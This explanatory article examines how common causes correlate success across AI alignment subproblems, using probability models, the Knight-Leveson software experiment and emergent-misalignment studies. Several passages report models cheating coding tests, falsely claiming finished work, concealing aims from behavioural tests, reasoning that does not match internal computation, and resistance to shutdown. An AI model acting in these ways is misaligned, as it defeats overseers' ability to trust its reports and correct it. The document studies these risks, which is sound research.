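# Common causes that correlate success across AI alignment subproblems

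## What the subproblems are and why their probabilities are multiplied

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and to keep them doing it as they become more capable. Researchers commonly divide it into subproblems that must each be solved, such as telling a system what to pursue or evaluating work that people cannot check themselves. The simplest way to estimate the chance of overall success is to multiply the chances of solving each subproblem. This is correct only if the outcomes are independent, which is doubtful for alignment because the same people, methods and deadlines affect several subproblems.

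"Alignment" has several definitions. A common one, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is that an AI's goals, values and behaviours match what its creators or operators intend. But scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have, so most current research deals only with behaviour. Such research can miss a system that behaves as intended in every test for reasons that will not hold later.

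### Five subproblems

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) splits alignment failures into two kinds. People may specify the wrong goal, or they may specify the right goal and get a system that learned to pursue a different one. The solutions tend to be very different, though the failures often interact and amplify each other. Three more subproblems arise once systems do work that people struggle to follow, for a total of five.

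The first subproblem is specification, which means saying what the system should pursue. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that engineers use for learning. Its main example is a self-driving car. Nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula, so engineers may train the car to imitate human drivers, many of whom roll through stop signs. A worse problem is that emergencies are too rare to affect the average score much, so a model can improve that score by predicting routine driving more closely while getting worse at handling hazards.

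The second subproblem is generalization, which means training a system to behave as intended in new situations. A cow detector that has seen cows only in grassy fields may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose testing systems on requirements withheld from training, as engineers already test them on withheld examples. They concede that choosing faithful requirements and knowing when learning will extend to unseen ones are still open problems.

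The third subproblem is oversight, which means judging work that people cannot check. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) traces it to a classic list of AI accidents, where it appears as the problem of giving reliable feedback when humans cannot verify each decision. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describe tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more advanced one. If people reward the answers that look right to them, the errors that survive training will be the ones they tend to miss. This can happen even when the system conceals nothing.

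Detection, the fourth subproblem, concerns systems that do conceal something. Some misbehaviour is still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. It is harder to catch a model that produces exactly the outputs its trainers reward while pursuing another aim. Such a model would by definition pass any behavioural test, so investigators would have to examine its internal workings. Even that evidence is hard to interpret. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* recounts that researchers who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, found that its written reasoning routinely failed to match that computation on ordinary questions that involved no deception.

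The fifth subproblem is correctability, also called corrigibility, which requires that people remain able to correct the system or shut it down. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith begins his list of "rogue" behaviours with resistance to correction or shutdown. The list also includes manipulating the training process and misrepresenting motives or capabilities. Correctability is the fallback for the other four subproblems, since a mistake in specification matters less if people can still fix it.

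### What "solved" means, and the simple calculation

Carlsmith counts the alignment problem as solved when people have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely use their main beneficial capabilities, and have avoided a loss of control. He does not require the safety to be permanent or to extend to every more powerful system. His definition also allows a solution to come too late, for instance when one developer succeeds while another's rogue AI is already loose.

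In a calculation of the chance of success, a subproblem counts as solved only if the solution is in place in time and works on the first system capable enough for a failure to be catastrophic. A method that works on a weaker model does not yet qualify. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can currently test their solutions reliably only on models weaker than humans, and that the techniques may not carry over to more capable ones.

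Suppose each of the five subproblems has a 50% chance of being solved in this sense. The product is 0.5⁵ = 0.03125, or about 3%. At 80% each, the product is about 33%, and at 90% it is about 59%. For the product to reach 50%, each subproblem would need a chance of about 87%.

The calculation assumes that success requires solving every subproblem, which makes this a conjunctive model, and that the outcomes are independent. The 3% figure is the independent product, the result of multiplying the separate probabilities as though no outcome affected or was correlated with another. It can differ widely from the joint probability, the chance that all five subproblems are solved, which is the number we want.

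Neither number is the chance of avoiding disaster. Carlsmith notes that people could also avoid the alignment problem by not building superintelligent agents, or handle it by using them only for limited tasks or in very restrictive settings.

### Soares's list of what must go right

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a conjunctive model in 2022. He used it to explain why he put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with human-level ability across intellectual work) above 90% within the lifetimes of people now alive. He called it a toy model and divided its conditions into two groups, the state of the world and technical alignment.

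The first worldwide condition is that there is a strategy for deploying AGI that keeps the world from being destroyed, and that a leading organization knows of it and accepts it. That organization also needs time to build, align and deploy its system. Soares thought this very likely requires either that no one else be able to build AGI for several years or that all its rivals be very cautious. Governments must also not block the effort through erratic action.

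He listed several organizational conditions under technical alignment. Alignment researchers must have a central part in how the system is built. The bureaucracy around them must distinguish real solutions from fake ones under immense social and time pressure. People inside must notice warning signs and may also need a lot of standing to act on them. The team must not split or leak its methods. The other conditions are closer to the five subproblems. Researchers must see every lethal problem far enough ahead to solve it, their work must be able to accumulate unless they have a lot of time, and much of it must succeed before there is an AGI to study.

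The list is poorly suited to multiplication because it mixes technical problems with conditions that help determine whether they get solved, such as enough time and a bureaucracy that can recognize a real solution. Multiplying the chance of enough time by the chance of a technical solution treats the two as independent, even though the first affects the second. Soares did not assign probabilities to individual items or multiply them. He agreed that the items are correlated, above all through humanity's general competence, but remained pessimistic.

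He also wrote that some items trade off against each other, so good enough technical solutions might remove the need for good team dynamics or worldwide coordination. This weakens the claim that all of them are needed. If two independent conditions each have a 50% chance, there is a 25% chance that both hold and a 75% chance that at least one does. Each pair of items that can substitute for each other therefore raises the estimate. Soares also allowed for ways to bypass the whole list, such as emulating human brains in software before anyone builds AGI, and said that these set a minimum for the chance of success.

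A conjunctive model of success is also a disjunctive model of failure, because one unsolved subproblem is enough to cause failure. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies this model to ten difficulties. Its author thinks people could address each one individually, but that together they leave "a very dark situation". The essay quotes a listener's account of an interview between the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. According to the listener, Patel treated human extinction as the end of a chain in which any link might break, while Yudkowsky treated human survival that way. Multiplying probabilities along a long chain makes the final outcome look improbable, whichever outcome it is. This can lead to the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone underestimates an event's probability by splitting the event into stages.

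### Independence and common causes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose book *The Direction of Time* was published posthumously in 1956, illustrated a common cause with a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling seriously ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights, so each has an overall chance of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%.

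If the two illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17 = 2.9% of nights. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 7.3%, about two and a half times as high. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has occurred. It equals the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the event known to have occurred. Given that the leading man is ill, the leading lady's chance of illness is 0.073 / 0.17, or 43%. Two events are independent when knowing that one has occurred doesn't change the probability of the other, so if the illnesses were independent, her chance would have stayed at 17%. Two events are positively correlated when one is more probable given the other. The illnesses are correlated because they have a common cause, the tainted food, which makes both more likely.

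Reichenbach's principle says that when two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and they are independent once that cause is held fixed. Suppose two actors eat the same food, and each falls ill 80% of the time on nights when it is tainted and 10% of the time on other nights. Both fall ill on 64% of tainted nights (0.8 × 0.8) and 1% of other nights (0.1 × 0.1). Someone who already knows whether the food was tainted learns nothing more about one actor from the other's illness. In Reichenbach's phrase, the cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

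A little algebra gives the size of the gap between the joint probability and the independent product. For a cause C that is either present or absent, and effects A and B that it screens off from each other:

p(A and B) − p(A) × p(B) = p(C) × [1 − p(C)] × [p(A given C) − p(A given not C)] × [p(B given C) − p(B given not C)]

For the actors, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0441, which equals 0.073 − 0.0289. A shared factor creates a gap only if it is uncertain and affects both outcomes. If the food were always tainted, each actor's own probability would already reflect that, and the gap would be zero. If the factor makes one outcome more likely and the other less likely, the gap is negative and the product overstates the probability of both.

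Philosophers still dispute how generally the common cause principle holds, and some of the complications apply to alignment. Subproblems may be correlated without a common cause because solving one helps to solve another. They may also overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dart thrown at random, where landing in a small region is correlated with landing in the larger region around it, though neither event causes the other. Specification and oversight overlap somewhat in this way, since a person who cannot recognize good work will have trouble specifying it. When there are several common causes, holding one fixed leaves the correlation due to the others. If a cause comes in degrees, as research time does, sorting it into "short" and "long" will generally leave some correlation within each group.

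### A shared cause and a shared error

A common cause makes the subproblems more likely to succeed or fail together, whereas an error shared across a forecaster's estimates affects only the forecast. Suppose five subproblems are independent and each has a 50% chance of being solved, but a forecaster who is too optimistic about AI research in general gives each one 80%. Multiplying these estimates gives a 33% chance that all five will be solved. The true chance is still 3%, because the forecaster's error doesn't affect the subproblems.

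Bowkis and colleagues describe an error of this sort in safety assessment. In their example, ten research papers each offer evidence that a new AI system is not pursuing a hidden objective. Treating the papers as independent makes the danger look small. If all ten rely on the same unexamined theory of how AI systems behave, the danger is much greater than it looks, even if no single paper contains a mistake of its own. They also cite nineteenth-century physics, when a great many physicists were wrong at once because they accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves.

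The same worry can count against pessimists. MIRI's essay describes a common objection that someone with dozens of arguments for disaster may be making one unnoticed reasoning error that undermines many of them at once. The author grants that the future is hard to predict but replies that the core of the case is simple enough to judge.

It matters whether something is a common cause or a shared error because the remedies differ. More research time may improve the real odds on several subproblems, whereas a better forecast improves the odds only if somebody acts on it. A false theory is a shared error if an outside forecaster holds it, but a common cause if the people building the system do, since it can then make them fail at generalization, oversight and detection.

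### The five shared factors

Five factors could plausibly affect several subproblems at once, as the restaurant's food affects the actors. The first is the traits a network learns. Training may give a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, a general disposition such as honesty that affects many of its behaviours. The second is scientific understanding of networks. Researchers who could explain why a network acts as it does would be better able to predict its behaviour in new situations and to detect a concealed aim. The third is research time, the interval before the system that matters arrives, which limits how many attempts people get at every subproblem. The fourth is developer competence, which is how well the organization building the system finds, judges and fixes problems, and acts on what it finds. The fifth is civilizational adequacy, which is how well society's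 institutions, incentives and coordination handle a problem of this kind. It partly determines how much research time there will be and how competent the developer will be.

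## How correlation changes the product of probabilities

If five subproblems each have a 50% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the subproblems tend to succeed in the same circumstances or in different ones.

### Limits that hold whatever the correlation

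For n outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the joint probability always lies within two limits known as the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ p(all) ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

The upper bound holds because all the subproblems together cannot succeed more often than the least likely one does. The joint probability reaches this bound when every other subproblem succeeds whenever the least likely one does.

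The lower bound on the joint probability comes from adding the probabilities of failure. A subproblem with probability p of success fails with probability 1 − p, and the chance that at least one of the n subproblems fails is at most the sum of these failure probabilities, n − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ). Subtracting this sum from 1 gives the bound. The joint probability equals the bound when no two subproblems ever fail together, because the chance of at least one failure then equals the sum. If the failure probabilities add up to 1 or more, the lower bound is zero.

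For five equally likely subproblems, the bounds and the independent product are:

| Chance of each | Lower bound | Independent product | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 95.1% | 99% |

Correlation matters most to forecasters with middling or low estimates. If a forecaster gives each of the five subproblems a 50% chance of success, the joint probability could be 16 times the independent product. A forecaster who gives each 99% can ignore correlation, since it could change the joint probability by only four percentage points. Correlation also can't raise the joint probability above the chance of solving the least likely subproblem. If one of the five has a 5% chance of success, the joint probability is at most 5%, however strongly the other four are correlated.

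### Averaging over a common cause

To find where the joint probability falls between the bounds, we need to know how the outcomes are related. Suppose they are related only through a common cause C, which could be as simple as "good or bad" or could take any value on a scale. Once C is fixed at some value c, it screens the outcomes off from one another, so at that value the separate probabilities can be multiplied. The joint probability is the average of these products over all the values C might take, with each value weighted by its probability:

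p(all) = average over c of [p₁(c) × p₂(c) × … × pₙ(c)]

Here p₁(c) is the chance that the first subproblem succeeds when the common cause has the value c. The independent product instead averages each subproblem's chance over c first and then multiplies the averages.

If every subproblem's chance of success rises with the factor, multiplying the chances at each value of the factor and then averaging never gives a smaller answer than averaging each chance first and then multiplying. The proof compares two values of the factor, c and d, drawn independently at random. The higher value gives both the first and second subproblems at least as high a chance as the lower one, so p₁(c) − p₁(d) and p₂(c) − p₂(d) never have opposite signs and their product is never negative. Averaged over all pairs of draws, that product equals twice the average of p₁ × p₂ minus twice the product of the two averages,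 so the average of p₁ × p₂ can't be smaller than the product of the averages. Because p₁ × p₂ also rises with the factor, the same argument applies to p₁ × p₂ and the chance of solving a third subproblem.

The result also holds for several shared factors if they are independent and none lowers the chance of solving any subproblem. It can fail if the factors are negatively correlated, for instance if the most competent developers tended to have the least research time.

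### A factor that is either good or bad

The simplest case is a two-state world. Suppose a shared factor is good or bad with equal chance. In the good state each of five subproblems succeeds 90% of the time, and in the bad state each succeeds 10% of the time. Each subproblem then has an overall chance of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, as before. The chance that all five succeed is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295

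which is more than nine times the independent product of 0.031. Almost all of it comes from the good state, since five successes in the bad state are a one-in-100,000 event.

Multiplying the five subproblems' probabilities of success gives the same answer, 0.295, provided that each probability takes account of the earlier successes. The first subproblem has a 50% chance. If every earlier subproblem has succeeded, the second has an 82% chance, the third 89%, and the fourth and fifth about 90% each. The chances rise because each success is evidence that the factor is in its good state. One success raises the probability of the good state from 50% to 90%, and two raise it to nearly 99%. Further successes can raise it only slightly, so the chance of the next success levels off at the good state's 90%. The example does not require the solution to one subproblem to help with another.

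The factor makes extreme outcomes more common and mixed ones rarer, but it leaves the expected number of successes at two and a half out of five. The chance that all five subproblems fail also rises, from 3.1% to 29.5%. In a conjunctive model, this rise doesn't lower the chance of overall success, because solving two subproblems out of five is as much a failure as solving none.

A weak factor has much less effect. If the success rates in the two states are 60% and 40%, the joint probability is only 4.4%. It is 8.5% for rates of 70% and 30%, 16% for 80% and 20%, and 48% for 99% and 1%. A common cause is therefore a reason to dismiss the independent product only if it makes a large difference to most of the subproblems and people are quite unsure which state they are in.

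### Longer lists of subproblems

The gap between correlated and independent estimates grows with the number of subproblems. The table below gives each subproblem a 50% chance of success and compares four assumptions about how their outcomes are related. In the third row, all subproblems share the same success rate, which is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. In the last row, the subproblems all succeed or all fail.

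| | 2 subproblems | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 3.1% | 0.098% | 0.000095% |
| Two-state world (90% or 10%) | 41% | 30% | 17% | 6.1% |
| Uniformly distributed success rate | 33% | 17% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| Perfect correlation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the third row, if the success rate is x, all n subproblems succeed with probability xⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all rates from 0 to 1. The first subproblem succeeds with probability 1/2, and each success raises the probability of the next, to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. The probability rises more slowly than in the two-state world because there are many intermediate rates to rule out. A factor such as competence, which might shift the odds of success along a smooth logistic curve, would produce a different spread of rates and different numbers.

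With 20 subproblems, the probability of solving all of them is about one in a million if they are independent, but about one in 16 in the two-state world. So a long list of plausible obstacles can support almost any conclusion unless we specify how the obstacles are related.

### Why pairwise correlation does not settle the answer

The correlation coefficient is the usual way to summarize the relation between two subproblems in one number. It is 0 for two independent outcomes and 1 for two that always go together. When each outcome has a 50% chance, it equals [p(both) − 0.25] / 0.25. Any two subproblems in the two-state world therefore have a correlation of (0.41 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.64. With a uniformly distributed rate, the correlation is 0.33.

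These numbers do not determine the probability of success on every subproblem in a longer list. With 30 subproblems, that probability is 2.1% in the two-state world and 3.2% with the uniformly distributed rate, even though the pairwise correlation is weaker in the second case.

Two models can agree on each subproblem's chance of success and on the correlation between each pair, yet differ greatly on the chance that many subproblems all succeed. For example, the two states can be replaced with a success rate drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. One symmetric curve gives each subproblem a 50% chance of success and each pair a correlation of 0.64, as in the two-state world. The probability that all subproblems succeed is then identical in both models for two or three subproblems. For five, it is about 32% with the beta distribution and 30%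 in the two-state world. For 20, it is about 21% with the beta distribution and 6.1% in the two-state world.

The difference comes from the most favourable circumstances. In the two-state world the success rate never exceeds 90%, and at that rate 20 successes in a row happen only 12% of the time. This beta distribution is U-shaped, with most of its weight near 0 and 1, and it gives about a 15% chance that the rate exceeds 99%. At a rate of 99%, 20 successes in a row happen 82% of the time. Information about pairs does little to determine how likely such a favourable state is, so a forecaster's pairwise judgements alone are not enough to calculate the chance of solving a long list of subproblems.

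The probability that three or more subproblems all succeed can't be calculated from their individual probabilities and pairwise correlations alone, even when every correlation is zero. Suppose two subproblems are independent with a 50% chance each, and a third succeeds exactly when the first two have the same outcome. Every pair is independent, yet all three succeed 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% that multiplying their probabilities gives. If the third instead succeeds exactly when the first two have different outcomes, every pair is still independent, but all three never succeed together. Real subproblems are unlikely to be linked this neatly.

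### A floor under the joint probability

The beta example suggests a more direct way to argue that a long list is not hopeless. Pick a favourable state of the world, call it good, and ask how likely it is and how likely complete success would be in it. Complete success happens either in the good state or outside it, and leaving out the second possibility gives a floor:

p(all) ≥ p(good) × p(all given good)

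In the two-state world with five subproblems, the floor is 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.295, which is nearly the whole joint probability. The inequality holds for any definition of the good state, even if the subproblems aren't independent within it, and doesn't require an estimate of what happens in other states.

With a floor of this kind, the length of the list stops mattering only if each subproblem is nearly certain to succeed in the good state. Suppose the good state has a 50% chance and the subproblems are independent within it. If each has a 90% chance of success in that state, the floor drops from 30% for five subproblems to 6.1% for 20. At 99%, it drops only from 48% to 41%, and at 99.9%, from 49.8% to 49%. For 20 subproblems to have even a 50% chance of all succeeding in the good state, each needs about a 97% chance there.

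An optimist who accepts a list of 20 requirements and still puts the joint probability at 20% might say that there is a 25% chance of a good state and an 80% chance of complete success in it. They would then have to defend a chance of about 98.9% for each of the 20 subproblems in the good state. That figure may be reasonable if most of the subproblems are the same difficulty under different names, or if one scientific advance would solve them together. It is much harder to defend if several would remain open even for an excellent developer with plenty of time.

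A single subproblem that the common factor doesn't help with can greatly reduce the chance of solving all five. Suppose four have a 99% chance of success in the good state, while the fifth has a 50% chance in either state. The floor on the chance of solving all five is then 0.5 × 0.99⁴ × 0.5, or 24%, about half of what it would be if the factor helped with the fifth as much as with the others.

A more demanding definition of the good state makes complete success more likely within that state but makes the state itself less likely. At the extreme, the good state is defined as the one in which everything succeeds. The floor then equals the joint probability and doesn't help estimate it. The argument is useful only when there is independent evidence for both the probability of the good state and the probability of complete success within it.

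### When a factor pulls subproblems apart

All of these examples assume that the factor makes every subproblem easier or every subproblem harder, which may be wrong. For example, a more capable AI system might generalize better from its training to new situations but also make oversight harder, because its work would be more difficult for people to check.

Such a reversal can undo most of the benefit of the correlation. In the two-state world, let four subproblems succeed 90% of the time in the good state and 10% in the bad one, as before, but let the fifth do the opposite. Each still has a 50% chance overall. The joint probability is now

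0.5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.033

which is almost the same as the independent product. Changing the direction of one subproblem out of five has reduced the joint probability from 29.5% to 3.3%, although six of the ten pairs remain strongly and positively correlated. If two of the five are reversed, the joint probability drops to 0.4%, well below the independent product.

An average over many correlations can therefore mislead. Even if most pairs of subproblems tend to succeed together, one important exception would be enough to make the independent product accurate or too optimistic instead of too pessimistic.

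### The opposite effect on backups

Positive correlation raises the chance that everything works, but it lowers the chance that at least one thing works. For any two outcomes,

p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B)

so with fixed separate probabilities, every percentage point added to "both" comes off "either".

Suppose there is a 30% chance that researchers solve alignment in theory before they need it, and a 30% chance that developers get by without a full theory by fixing problems as they appear. If the two are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one works and a 9% chance that both do. Both are more likely to work if alignment is easy, so they are probably correlated. If the correlation lowers the chance that at least one works to 40%, the chance that both work must rise to 20%. The correlation therefore reduces the chance of success by 11 percentage points if either approach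 is enough, and increases it by the same amount if both are needed.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has raised this point about his own reasons for optimism. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, he lists several "saving throws", a tabletop gaming term for dice rolls that let a player escape harm. There may be no real alignment problem. If there is one, people may cope with it just by trying, or work out a solution on paper in advance. If they do neither, they may still decline to build AI systems that would destroy what they value. Christiano put the expected damage from failing to align AI at about 10% of the future's value, a number he said he had made up.

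He conceded that the saving throws are correlated in an unhelpful way, because incompetent people are more likely both to leave the problem unsolved and to fail to coordinate. Correlation through competence raises the chance that joint requirements are all met, but it also raises the chance that backups all fail. Its effect on the total risk depends on whether the situation is better described as a list of requirements or a list of backups.

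Christiano also thought that the saving throws interact better than simple multiplication implies, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A partial theory might be enough if developers are also fairly good at fixing problems as they appear. As a rough illustration of a case that fits neither "all must work" nor "any one will do", suppose each of two independent efforts supplies none, half or all of what is needed, with equal chance. At least one of them supplies everything 56% of the time, but together they supply enough 67% of the time, because two halves are also enough.

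Many real situations fall between those two extremes. Soares, for example, allowed that some items on his list could substitute for others. The next table shows the probability of overall success when only some of the five subproblems need to be solved.

| Successes needed | Independent | Two-state world |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 3.1% | 30% |
| At least four | 19% | 46% |
| At least three | 50% | 50% |
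| At least two | 81% | 54% |
| At least one | 97% | 70% |

In this symmetrical example, correlation helps when success requires solving at least four of the five subproblems, makes no difference when it requires three, and hurts when it requires only one or two. The change is large even when only one of the five is dispensable, so it's worth establishing whether every subproblem on a list is necessary before arguing about how correlated they are.

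A plan can also combine both structures. Suppose the main plan requires all five subproblems in the two-state world, and a backup has a 30% chance of preventing disaster if the main plan fails. If the backup is independent of the main plan, the chance that at least one works is 51%. If the backup depends on the same factor as the main plan, working 54% of the time in the good state and 6% in the bad one, the chance is 44%. If the subproblems and the backup are all independent of each other, it is 32%. The common cause improves the overall odds in this case, but they are best when the main plan's parts succeed together and the backup doesn't depend on the same factor.

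### Programs that failed together

Nobody can rerun the development of advanced AI to count how often its subproblems are solved together, but software engineers have made a comparable count with computer programs. In N-version programming, several people write separate programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 but was long used mostly in safety-critical systems, partly because of its cost. Language models have now made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again.

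The method's advertised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which studied 27 programs written by students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program implemented a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

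Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst was right on 99%. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This actually happened 1,255 times. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

The gap widens for larger groups of programs, as it does for longer lists of subproblems. If the programs failed independently at the same rates, three or more would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million tests. The published counts show 704 such tests, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

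Pairs of programs differed greatly in how often they failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program that failed more often overall failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, we would expect less than one shared failure. The overlap was the largest possible given each program's failure rate, which is called the Fréchet upper bound. The least reliable program shared 15 failures with another of the Virginia programs, close to the 11 expected by chance.

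These shared failures hurt a system that relies on voting, because they let a wrong answer win, but they slightly raise the chance of meeting a conjunctive requirement. If the failures had been independent, all 27 programs would have been correct on about 98.1% of the tests. The published counts imply about 98.4%. The gain is small because each program was so reliable that the bounds left little room for improvement.

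Copying and similar training do not seem to explain the pattern, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson also judged that the specification did not cause the common faults, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. Some of the faults came from ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The programmers also gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest.

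However, a shared mistake didn't always make programs fail together. The cosine error caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. The correlation between two outcomes depends on when a shared weakness causes failures, as well as on whether the weakness exists.

Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result applied to all software, because they had tested only one fairly small program and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their studies. They concluded that N-version programming might still work but could be less reliable than the theory predicted. Some proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of describing it inaccurately.

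A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had explained mathematically, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, how separately written programs can fail together. They observed that some inputs may be hard for everyone, and for each input they considered the proportion of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. If programmers are chosen at random, two programs fail independently on any particular input. Across all inputs, however, the chance that both fail is the average of the squared proportion, whereas multiplying their separate failure probabilities gives the square of the average proportion. The first exceeds the second by the variance of the proportion. This is the common-cause formula again, with the difficulty of the input as the common cause.

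Eckhardt and Lee gave the example of two coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with each condition equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. Programs fail independently across all inputs only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. A low failure rate doesn't guarantee independence, because rare failures can still cluster on the same few inputs. They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe programs whose chance of failing together varies from one input to another.

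Even slight clustering of failures on the same inputs can greatly increase the number of programs needed for a reliable majority vote. In one hypothetical case, all programs are right on the same 98.98% of inputs, and no more than 10% of programs fail on any other input. A majority vote would need five programs to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it needs 17 with the clustering. If more than half of all programs would fail on some input, adding programs makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

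Testing may make the clustering worse. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may mostly catch mistakes that only one programmer makes and miss misconceptions that many share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse.

Knight and Leveson's experiment is only partly comparable to alignment. Its 27 programmers all attempted the same task, while specification, oversight and the other alignment subproblems are different tasks, so they have fewer opportunities to share a specific mistake. Knight and Leveson could also measure joint failures directly by testing the programs on a million inputs. The factors behind alignment will take only one set of values, so researchers have to infer the correlation from evidence about how those factors work. Even for software,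 Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify taking it as an axiom.

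## Whether a model's aligned behaviours rise and fall together

Training might give a network many separate habits, such as admitting uncertainty in medical answers and not cheating on coding tests, which developers would have to get right one by one. Or it might give the network something closer to a general character, so that one decision by developers could improve or spoil many behaviours at once. That character would then be a common cause of success across subproblems.

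*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) draws on a version of this idea that researchers at Anthropic call the persona selection model. A language model first learns from a huge body of text to imitate many kinds of speaker. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. Training on one topic can then change behaviour on other topics, because it changes the character the model plays.

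Researchers can test this by training a model on something narrow and seeing what else changes. They can also score many models on many behaviours and see whether the same models do well on all of them. A correlation across models is weaker evidence of a general character, since it would also appear if some developers put more work into everything.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialized dataset. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example is called emergent misalignment. Most of it disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so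 the insecure code alone can't explain the misbehaviour, and the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found them in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations for why training on bad examples of a narrow task also changes a model's behaviour on other topics. In the first, the bad examples shift the network's internal estimate of what kind of author is writing, and the network uses that estimate on every topic. In the second, the changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. Only the first explanation implies that the link between topics exists before the bad training starts.

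To look for such a link, Nadaf had the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write a response, then fed that response back through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the response was identical both times, any difference in the network's activity came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code and sports, and summarized each domain's differences as a subspace, a set of four directions among the 5,120 numbers that the network passes from layer to layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 expected by chance.

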